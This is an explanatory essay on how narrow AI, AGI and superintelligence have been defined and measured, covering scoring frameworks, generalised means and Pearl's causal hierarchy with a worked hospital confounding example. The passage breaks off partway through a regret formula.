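# From narrow AI to general intelligence to superintelligence: the milestones claimed and what is still missing

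## Where the three stages come from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that tries to make machines do what takes intelligence in people. Many writers describe its past and expected future as three stages. The first is narrow AI, which means systems built for one task or a small family of tasks, no matter how well they do them. The second is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across the range of cognitive tasks, though researchers dispute the exact threshold. The third is artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

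IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is the usual example of narrow AI. In 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, but it could not have played draughts or explained what a chess queen is.

AGI has no agreed example, so people have to describe the sort of machine they mean. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*, gives a demanding description of AGI as a system that could run a company and do any job people do mainly by computer or telephone, at least as well as the person who now holds it. The chapter illustrates superintelligence with a great many such machines, each well beyond the top human expert, running at a hundred times human speed and coordinating smoothly.

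### How the words arose

The idea of a machine that matches people is older than the name of the field. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, hoped that machines would eventually "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". He was unsure whether to start with something abstract, such as chess, or to give a machine the best sense organs available and teach it English the way one teaches a child. He thought researchers should try both. Five years later, the computer scientist John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in a proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College. According to Nautilus' *How Artificial Intelligence Got Its Name* (2026), he wanted to distinguish the new work from cybernetics, the existing study of control and communication in animals and machines.

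The third stage, superintelligence, got a name before the second, general intelligence. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good, a former colleague of Turing's, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He expected such a machine to set off an "intelligence explosion" by designing still better ones. He had little interest in a machine of ordinary intellect, which he wrote would be uneconomical to build. But if engineers could build one at all, he thought, spending twice as much would fairly probably produce ultraintelligence.

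The term "artificial general intelligence" first appears in a paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud feared an arms race between states with self-replicating factories and fully automated armies. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are usable wherever industrial or military operations would otherwise need a human intelligence. These systems had to be able to replace human brains in work ranging from running a mine to planning a battle, but they did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, credits Gubrud with the first use of the term but quotes his definition without the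 words "industrial or military". Without those words, the definition reads like a description of a mind rather than of a substitute for workers and soldiers, which is what Gubrud was describing.

The phrase spread from a second, independent coinage in the early 2000s. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would annoy people. In his 2011 post *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends to ask for a better title. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, came up with "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so"; Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, give 2001. Neither Goertzel nor Legg knew of Gubrud's paper at the time. The book came out in November 2006 as *Artificial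 General Intelligence*.

An obvious alternative to "AGI" was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil used in much the same sense. Goertzel objected that its opposite, "weak AI", was a poor description of a chess player as strong as Deep Blue, and that philosophers already used "strong AI" to mean something else. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, gave the name to the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind. That thesis is separate from the question of what a machine can do, since a machine might do every human job without having a mind. Some people still say "strong AI" when they mean AGI, which causes confusion.

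In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the book's opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel used "narrow AI" critically, for programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis or driving. An AGI could solve many kinds of complex problem in many domains and would control itself autonomously. They argued that general intelligence had been the field's original aim, that most researchers had given it up because it was so hard, and that work on it now had a reputation similar to that of work on perpetual motion.

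By then the third stage had its modern name, superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, among them social skills, wisdom and creative work in science. The definition left open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious. Bostrom, a philosopher, excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are worse than an individual at many others. The scientific community, for example, can't hold a conversation. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the word.

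In September 2026 President Trump gave the word a second, official meaning in the United States by ordering federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" for the whole field, including today's software. Scientific societies still use the older term. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, cited in Nautilus, compared the change to renaming biology "eternal life technologies".

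### Breadth and level

These definitions concern two different things: how many kinds of task a machine can do and how well it does them.

| Source | What the machine is called | Breadth | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | (no special term) | all purely intellectual fields | able to compete with people |
| Good | ultraintelligent machine | all intellectual activities | far beyond the cleverest person |
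| Gubrud | advanced AGI | any industrial or military work that needs human intelligence | the brain's complexity and speed, or more |
| Bostrom | superintelligence | practically every field | far beyond the best human brains |
| Pennachin and Goertzel | AGI | many problems in many domains | none given |
| Keep the Future Human | "full" AGI | essentially all human cognitive tasks | top human expert or better |

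A system can rank high on breadth and low on level, or the reverse. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the science journalist George Musser observes that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, which are systems trained to predict text, were general but barely articulate. An early one would attempt a translation, a poem or a sum, but do all of them badly.

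The three-stage story combines two separate measures, breadth and level of ability. Deep Blue was already past the human level at chess, but it lacked the breadth of AGI. ASI differs from AGI in level. In this story, machines gain breadth first and then rise above the human level, but real machines need not follow that path.

AI may skip the middle stage, human-level intelligence. Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point." According to the glossary at AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, AI will probably be vastly superhuman at some important tasks while it is still weaker than people at others. If so, by the time a machine's worst skill reaches the human level, its best skills will be far beyond it, and the first "human-level" machine will be superhuman in most respects. Gubrud thought in 1997 that AI would probably bypass human equivalence, because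 a machine that reproduced human intelligence would also never tire, and its makers could copy it without twenty years of schooling.

Under a looser definition that requires breadth but no particular level of ability, AGI has already existed for some years. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds this view and dates AGI to when machines began to have language.

Breadth can mean either the number of tasks a system does now or the range of tasks it could learn to do. Pennachin and Goertzel wanted both. Their requirements included learning from the environment and from teachers, and getting better at new types of problem with experience. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, denies that current systems are general, because he thinks a truly intelligent machine would not have to take in the entire internet first. People are not perfectly general either. Pennachin and Goertzel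 point out that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation.

### How today's systems work, and how people test them

Most of the systems in the current debate begin as language models. Developers train a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in a huge amount of text. After each prediction, a procedure adjusts the numbers to make the right word a little more likely. Predicting well requires knowledge as well as grammar. For example, a model that reliably completes sentences about boiling kettles on mountains has picked up some physics. The resulting model continues text, which is not the same as answering questions, so developers train it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its answers,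 and problems in mathematics and programming. A computer can check the solutions to these problems, and training can then reinforce whatever reasoning led to a correct one.

Developers then connect the model to tools. The model writes a request, such as a web search or a piece of code to run. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model is reading. An agent is a model that repeats this loop towards a goal, sometimes for hundreds of steps.

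"Narrow" is a poor word for such a system. Its initial training had a single task, predicting text, but the same system can draft a contract, repair a program and explain the subjunctive, and nobody built it specifically for any of those jobs. Agüera y Arcas explains this by saying that text prediction is a special sort of task because it involves many other abilities. Keep the Future Human calls such systems "general-purpose AI" and reserves "full" AGI for much more capable ones.

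Researchers mostly measure how capable a system is with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The score depends on both the model and the harness, the software around the model that decides what it sees, remembers and can do during a test. Changing only the harness can change the score greatly. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a benchmark that puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments without verbal instructions. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on it in the organisers' standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

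Which of the two numbers measures Astra's ability? Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose the system's components and users never interact with the model alone. They concede that this has an odd consequence, a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

A score also can't show whether a system has reached "human level" without a human baseline, the measured performance of a described group of people on the same tasks. The choice of people matters a good deal, because individuals differ so much at any given kind of mental work that Keep the Future Human denies there is a human level at all. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, given the same instructions and tools as the machine. That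 is a reasonable group, but a system could beat its median member at everything and still fall well short of the specialists Bostrom had in mind.

Measured skill by skill against almost any baseline, current systems have a jagged profile, far above human level in some areas and below it in others. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, on models that solve complex mathematical problems yet struggle with "some very dumb problems". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects AGI itself to be jagged, with a floor high enough for almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. An average score hides this unevenness. People can disagree in good faith about whether machines have overtaken humans because they are looking at different skills, and quite a lot of the public quarrel about AGI is of this sort.

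Several AI industry leaders said in 2026 that AGI had arrived or nearly had, while other researchers think it is nowhere in sight. Judging between them requires answering three questions. The first is whether any system has already moved from narrow to general intelligence, by a definition fixed in advance. The second is whether that step requires common sense (the everyday knowledge that people usually leave unstated) and a causal model (a representation of what influences what). The third is whether superintelligence follows once machines match people, as Good believed, or is a separate achievement that could take far longer or never come.

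## How general intelligence is defined and scored

OpenAI's charter has defined AGI since 2018 as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To apply this definition, someone would have to list the kinds of work people do for money and check whether machines do most of that work better than people. The definition depends only on results, so a system with no common sense would pass if its work were better than a person's.

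OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but "most" could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most of what employers pay in wages. A system might meet one of these standards years before it meets another. OpenAI also does not specify whether the system has to beat a typical worker or a good one, or whether physical work such as plumbing and nursing counts. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues suspect in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) that physical work does not count, because OpenAI closed its robotics research division in 2021. If so, the definition covers much less of the economy than it appears to.

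Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind raise two further objections. Some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no clear price. The definition also seems to require companies to deploy the system, which the law might prevent even if the system were capable enough. This second objection is weaker, since a machine could meet the definition by outperforming people in a trial.

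In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated that the company's mission is to make AGI benefit all of humanity, but he did not define AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses a definition close to the one in OpenAI's charter but requires only work at or above the human level. The report also shows how much forecasts depend on the definition. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Definitions don't explain all the disagreement, though. The report notes that people in the same organisation still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

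### A grid instead of a threshold

Morris and colleagues propose rating a system's performance on a scale from 0 to 5 and judging separately whether it is narrow or general, rather than drawing a single line between AGI and everything else. The examples in the table date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
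| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet; this cell is ASI |

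A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better on a few. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the best language models Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they rated the models Level 1 (Emerging) overall.

The grid shows how much people differ in what they mean by AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig's view that language models were already AGI in 2023 corresponds to Level 1. Morris and colleagues match the definition in OpenAI's charter to Level 4 and think Level 2 best fits most other definitions. Two people can therefore agree about what a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

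The percentiles compare the system only with adults who have the skill in question, which makes them more demanding than they look. Its English has to match that of people fluent in English. Presumably its Finnish has to match that of Finnish speakers, and its tax advice that of people who know tax law. No one matches the median skilled adult at all of these tasks, so a Competent AGI would have a broader range of skills than any person, even if it were only ordinary at each one.

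Morris and colleagues propose no benchmark or list of tasks. They also hesitate to set the share of tasks a system must pass, saying only that it should be very high but probably below 100%. Their word "most" suggests a lower bar, since it normally means anything over half. They also write that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level. Taken literally, that rule would disqualify a system that passed 99% of the tests. Until someone settles the share, two careful people could put the same system at different levels.

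There is also no obvious reason to limit breadth to two values. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) replaces the two columns with several levels of generality. At level G.4, an agent can operate successfully across most human cognitive domains.

The grid rates autonomy on a separate scale, so a very capable system could still be a tool that a person fully controls, whereas OpenAI includes autonomy in its definition of AGI. The grid defines ASI as a system that outperforms every individual human at a wide range of tasks. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the grid, require more: an ASI must be more capable than large organisations of people.

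### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It tests for these abilities with the sort of questions psychologists put to people. The questions cover ten domains taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed the theory over about a century by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people do well. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

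| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | put a list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
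| Long-term memory storage | name a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | tell which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Both models score zero for storing new long-term memories. They keep what they learned in training, but neither could remember something a user told it the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and consider it perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI. The models lack continual learning, the ability to gain lasting knowledge or skills from experience after training.

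Common sense is worth 2 points, and GPT-4 already earned both. Speed, including reaction time and the circles, is worth 10. Even if common sense is the main thing missing from AI, the score would hardly reflect it. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable and say they chose equal ones to favour breadth.

The test proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues is a specification of tasks, with examples, rather than a fixed set of questions that a computer can mark. Anyone can try the tasks on a system and judge the answers. This keeps developers from simply training a system on the correct answers, but two graders may reach different totals, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect. They also report no measured scores for people. They say a score of 100 represents someone highly proficient in everything tested, which is more than a college degree implies. A typical graduate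 would presumably lose a few points if asked for both the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and the role of Iran's Guardian Council.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately keep money out of their definition. OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, but Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. In October 2025, they thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. The project's website lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so that prediction can't be checked against an official score for GPT-6 Astra or any other 2026 model.

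### What an average hides

Adding up ten equally weighted scores is equivalent to averaging them, so strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory, so a severe weakness in one domain limits what a system can do in others. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest components, and warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would be badly impaired.

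The mathematical tool for this is the generalised mean. For n scores s₁ to sₙ and a chosen number p, it is

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. As p falls, low scores count for more. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of all n scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p approaches minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score.

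Take a system that scores 0.9 in nine domains and 0.1 in the tenth.

| Mean | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | (9 × 0.9 + 0.1) / 10 | 0.82 |
| Geometric | (0.9⁹ × 0.1)^(1/10) | 0.72 |
| Harmonic | 10 / (9/0.9 + 1/0.1) = 10 / 20 | 0.50 |
| Lowest score | | 0.10 |

A second system that scored 0.82 in every domain would get 0.82 on all four lines. The two systems have the same arithmetic mean, but for some purposes they differ. If each score is the chance of getting one step right, and a job needs all ten abilities once with no chance to correct mistakes, the even system finishes the job about 14% of the time and the uneven one about 4%. If each job instead needs only one ability, and each ability is needed equally often, the two systems do equally well and the arithmetic mean is the right summary. The choice of mean is therefore a claim about how much tasks mix abilities,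 which people could measure.

Fourati applies the formula to GPT-5, whose total he gives as 58 instead of 57. The score falls to 16 with the geometric mean and to 0 with the harmonic mean. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. With one zero among ten domains, making that number a thousand times smaller would cut the 16 to 8, so the score depends as much on the choice of number as on GPT-5's performance.

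Fourati considers the harmonic mean too harsh, because it reduces uneven but real progress to almost nothing. Using the lowest score alone would be worse still, since only improvement in the weakest domain would count as progress. His own measure averages M(p) over p from −1 to 1. It gives GPT-5 a score of 24 and GPT-4 a score of 7, and it depends much less on the floor. As support, he points out that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's score on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning benchmark. This is thin evidence, because his measure and the benchmark have no common scale, and a harder or easier benchmark would have favoured a different mean.

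Strict means have a more basic problem. A person deaf from birth would score close to zero on auditory processing, and therefore close to zero overall on the harmonic mean, yet nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. The objection to averaging is sound only for abilities that most others depend on, probably including memory, and the formula does not distinguish these from abilities a mind can do without.

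### Profiles, and which tools count

Burnell and colleagues do not calculate a total score. Their framework has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (of speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking. Executive functions include planning and resisting a wrong impulse. Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

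In the first stage of testing, testers give the system many tasks for each faculty, in varied formats. They keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party checks both the tasks and the results. In the second stage, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions. The third stage produces a profile that shows, for each faculty, the percentage of people the system outperformed, with a margin of uncertainty.

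Burnell and colleagues describe what some profiles would mean, but don't declare any of them to be AGI. A system below the median in even one faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks. One above the median in all ten would probably do well in many settings. They say a system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but they would want to examine it further before drawing conclusions.

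The share of people who are above the median in all ten faculties must be well under half. If the faculties were unrelated, it would be one in 1,024, but the true share is larger because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Any rule that requires a system to pass in every faculty also lets the weakest faculty decide the result, which is the problem Fourati saw in using the lowest score. A profile at least shows readers which faculties fell short.

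The framework is still a plan. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues published three profiles, all of hypothetical systems. They found large gaps in the available tests of learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, and announced a public contest on the data-science site Kaggle to build the missing tests.

The two groups also disagree about tools, which could decide how a system scores on memory. Hendrycks and colleagues say current systems rely on "capability contortions", such as reading a very long text because they can't form lasting memories, or running a web search because they misremember facts. They think these workarounds make a system look more general than it is. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, but they acknowledge that a memory test becomes a search test once the system can look up the answer. For example, an assistant that writes notes to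 a file and consults them the next day could remind its user of a shopping list, which is one of Hendrycks and colleagues' tests of long-term memory. Whether it has remembered the list or looked it up is partly a matter of definition. Practical tests would help, such as checking whether the notes still work after months of experience, when there are too many to reread. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that relying on very long texts, at least, would fail at that scale.

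### Learning instead of skill

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, rejects the starting point of all these schemes and defines AGI as a system that can "match the learning efficiency of humans". It considers automating most valuable work a useful goal but a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. The skill a chess program gains from playing millions of games against itself, for example, does not show how well it would handle an unfamiliar game.

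*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes a more exact definition by the AI researcher François Chollet. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, allowing for what its makers built in, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same score on a new game, one after ten minutes of play and the other after a million games. The first is more intelligent by this definition, although a test of finished skill would give them equal marks.

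By this definition, a system that learns quickly but knows very little could be an AGI, while one that can do every existing job might not be if it learned each job slowly. An employer would not care how the second system got its skills. But jobs change, and developers cannot train a system in advance for every use, so Morris and colleagues also count the ability to learn new skills as essential. Measuring that ability requires accounting for what the learner already knew. It is difficult to say what a language model that has read much of the internet already knew about a supposedly new game, or what an adult human knew after decades of seeing objects move. ARC Prize therefore designs tasks that depend on little prior knowledge.

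### Is human ability general?

Every definition so far uses people as the measure of generality. Goldfeder and colleagues, among them the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, think this is a mistake because human ability isn't general. "We feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots," they write. Evolution fitted people for the tasks that mattered to survival. Walking across a room feels easier than playing chess, although chess is much easier to program. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, is bad at chess compared with an ordinary chess program, and people can't echolocate as well as some animals.

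Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied in December 2025 that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough of these, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They seem to be right. Unlimited time and memory would also make many simple machines "general" in Hassabis's sense.

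Hendrycks and colleagues require the range of abilities of an educated adult, not ability at every possible task. Goldfeder and colleagues call this inconsistent because they think something limited to the human range is not "general". This objection does less damage to the definitions than they suppose. Replacing "general" with "as broad as a person's" removes the inconsistency and leaves the test unchanged. They anticipate this reply and insist that the words matter when a whole field is choosing its goal. They may be right, but that is a reason to change the name rather than the test.

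Goldfeder and colleagues' argument that one system can't be good at everything has a similar gap. It relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which is roughly that no learning method beats the rest on average across all possible problems. Most of those problems have no pattern, and nobody needs to solve them. The problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and the theorem does not rule out one system that handles them all. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry would match a specialist at either task, but they allow that a system might do so by sending each task to a specialised part of itself. Morris and colleagues would count that system as general, because they judge capabilities regardless of mechanism.

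In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", an AI that could learn to exceed people at any task they can do and could also learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. A clear advantage of this approach is that it gives credit for abilities outside the human range, which a test with a human ceiling does not. But the definition depends on the word "useful", which they admit they have not defined. They also fault OpenAI's definition because testing it would require an ever-growing list of tasks, but testing whether a system can learn to beat people at any task would require the same list. And since the target is to exceed people at everything they do, it is closer to superintelligence than to AGI, so it can't be used to judge whether AGI has arrived.

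### What the definitions leave out

Nearly all of these definitions leave out cost. A machine that did an accountant's work better than the accountant but cost ten times as much would count towards the "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's definition, yet it would change accountancy very little. Hendrycks and colleagues have a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

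Average scores usually hide how reliable a system is. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, but they did not give it the next level because it also drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. They thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most users found it hard to write instructions that produced its best work. If a definition of AGI leaves out a requirement such as reliability, a system can meet the definition without meeting that requirement.

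| Definition | Physical skill | Reliability | Cost | Other gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | unclear | only as part of "outperform" | absent | which people to compare with; how to count "most"; abilities with no price |
| Morris and colleagues | not required | part of performance, with no threshold of its own | absent | the list of tasks and the share to pass |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | excluded | 4 points of 100, for not inventing facts | absent | specialised job skills; measured human scores |
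| Burnell and colleagues | includes motor control, with little on touch | variation between attempts adds to the margin of uncertainty | absent | speed, willingness to take risks and performance in actual use, all of which need separate tests |
| ARC Prize | absent | absent | counts practice, not money | the skills a system already has |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | included, as part of "any task" | absent | counts learning time, not money | what makes a task useful |

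## The theoretical case that general intelligence needs a causal model

A machine may need a causal model to meet these definitions, although none of them mentions one. Pearl, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, did much to turn cause and effect into mathematics. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he concluded that "human-level AI cannot emerge solely from model-blind learning machines". By "model-blind" he meant machines that fit patterns in data without representing what produced the data. Others have shortened his conclusion to the claim that human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning.

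### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions into three levels. The first, association, concerns what one observation indicates about another. A shopper who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, and a shop can work out how much more likely from its sales records alone. The notation for association is P(y | x), the probability of y among the cases where x happened.

Intervention concerns what happens when somebody acts. If a shop wants to know what doubling its price would do, its past sales records may mislead it, because the causes of earlier price rises, such as a shortage, also affected sales. The notation is P(y | do(x)), where do(x) means someone sets x from outside.

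Counterfactuals concern what would have happened if something in a past case had been different. For example, if someone took an aspirin and their headache went away, would it have gone away without the aspirin? The notation is P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that y would have happened if x had, given that x′ and y′ actually happened.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, illustrate the distinction between seeing and doing with two dice. Anyone who sees that the total is 2 knows that both dice show 1, so the difference between them is zero. But if someone reports a total of 2 regardless of what the dice show, the difference between the dice does not change.

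Pearl argues partly from history that human-level AI needs the upper levels. Evolution took millions of years to give eagles their eyesight, while people developed eyeglasses and telescopes in about a thousand, which he attributes to their ability to imagine changes to the world before making them. This example doesn't prove his claim, but the need for the second level is hard to deny. Managers set prices and doctors choose treatments, so a machine that did most paid work would have to predict the effects of actions. It is less obvious whether the machine could learn to do this from data, and whether it would need a causal model or could rely on shortcuts.

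A causal model might also be necessary but not sufficient. According to *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), Pearl wants machines to match a three-year-old child first and thinks they must master causation to do so. As its title indicates, the paper disputes that causal reasoning would fix AI.

### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients, half of whom got a treatment.

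| | Mild cases | Severe cases | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 18 of 20 recovered (90%) | 40 of 80 recovered (50%) | 58 of 100 |
| Untreated | 64 of 80 recovered (80%) | 8 of 20 recovered (40%) | 72 of 100 |

Treated patients recovered more often than untreated ones among both mild and severe cases, by ten percentage points in each group. Overall, though, only 58% of treated patients recovered, against 72% of the untreated. The totals make the treatment look harmful because doctors gave it mostly to people who were already very ill. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of two things, in this case getting the treatment and failing to recover.

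To predict what would happen if everyone got the treatment, one has to weight the two groups by their share of all patients, which is half each:

P(recovery | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%

P(recovery | do(not treat)) = 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%

The general formula is P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over the values of the confounder z. The raw percentages use P(z | x) instead of P(z), so they count severe cases too heavily among the treated and too lightly among the untreated.

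This calculation assumes that severity came before the treatment, which the table doesn't show. If the hospital had instead chosen patients for treatment by lottery and recorded severity a week later, and the treatment had turned mild cases into severe ones, every number in the table could be the same. But then the treatment would have caused the extra severe cases, its true effect would be 58% against 72%, and the hospital should stop using it. The same records support opposite advice, depending on whether severity influenced treatment or treatment influenced severity. Pearl says more generally of the formula above that when z may influence both x and y, and x may influence y, the data can neither confirm nor refute these assumptions.

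A randomised trial avoids this problem. If a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, severity can't influence the choice, so comparing the raw percentages gives the treatment's causal effect.

Even a perfect trial can leave counterfactual questions unanswered, such as whether a patient with a severe case who was treated and did not recover would have recovered without the treatment. Suppose the trial finds that 50% of severe cases recover with the treatment and 40% without it. The treatment might rescue 10 patients in every 100 and harm nobody, in which case this patient would not have recovered without it. But the trial would give the same results if the treatment rescued 50 who would have stayed ill and harmed 40 who would have recovered on their own. Then 40 of the 50 treated patients who did not recover would have recovered without it, so this patient probably would have too.

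### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem proves that, for almost any set of causal mechanisms, complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions at the higher levels open. This is because some other set of mechanisms would produce exactly the same facts at the lower level but different facts above it. "Almost any" means that if the mechanisms were drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of drawing an exception would be zero. Exceptions do exist, such as when one variable simply copies another.

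A cause can also be uncorrelated with its effect. In one of their examples, half of the treated patients recover and so do half of the untreated patients, so treatment and recovery look unrelated. But a quarter of all patients would be saved by the treatment and don't get it, so treating everyone would raise recovery from 50% to 75%.

More data of the same kind and more computing power don't help, because such data doesn't contain the missing information. Assumptions about the causes can supply it. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a proof that causal inference is impossible, and most of their chapter explains how to combine lower-level data with partial knowledge of the causes. In the hospital example, it was enough to know that severity came first and that nothing else influenced both treatment and recovery.

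### Agents that cope with change

The hierarchy theorem is about answering causal questions, but most tasks aren't posed as causal questions. A system that sorts patients by risk, for example, only has to put them in the right order, and it might do so with rules of thumb that happen to work at other hospitals too. By 2024, AI systems were adapting to a wide range of tasks without being given causal models, which made Pearl's claim look doubtful. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, asked whether such systems must have learned a causal model anyway.

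Their setting is a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each value of a variable given its direct causes. An agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision. It then receives a payoff, or utility, that depends on the decision and on the state of the world. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing a decision from what it observes. Its regret, δ, is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible policy's:

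δ = E[U under the best policy] − E[U under the agent's policy]

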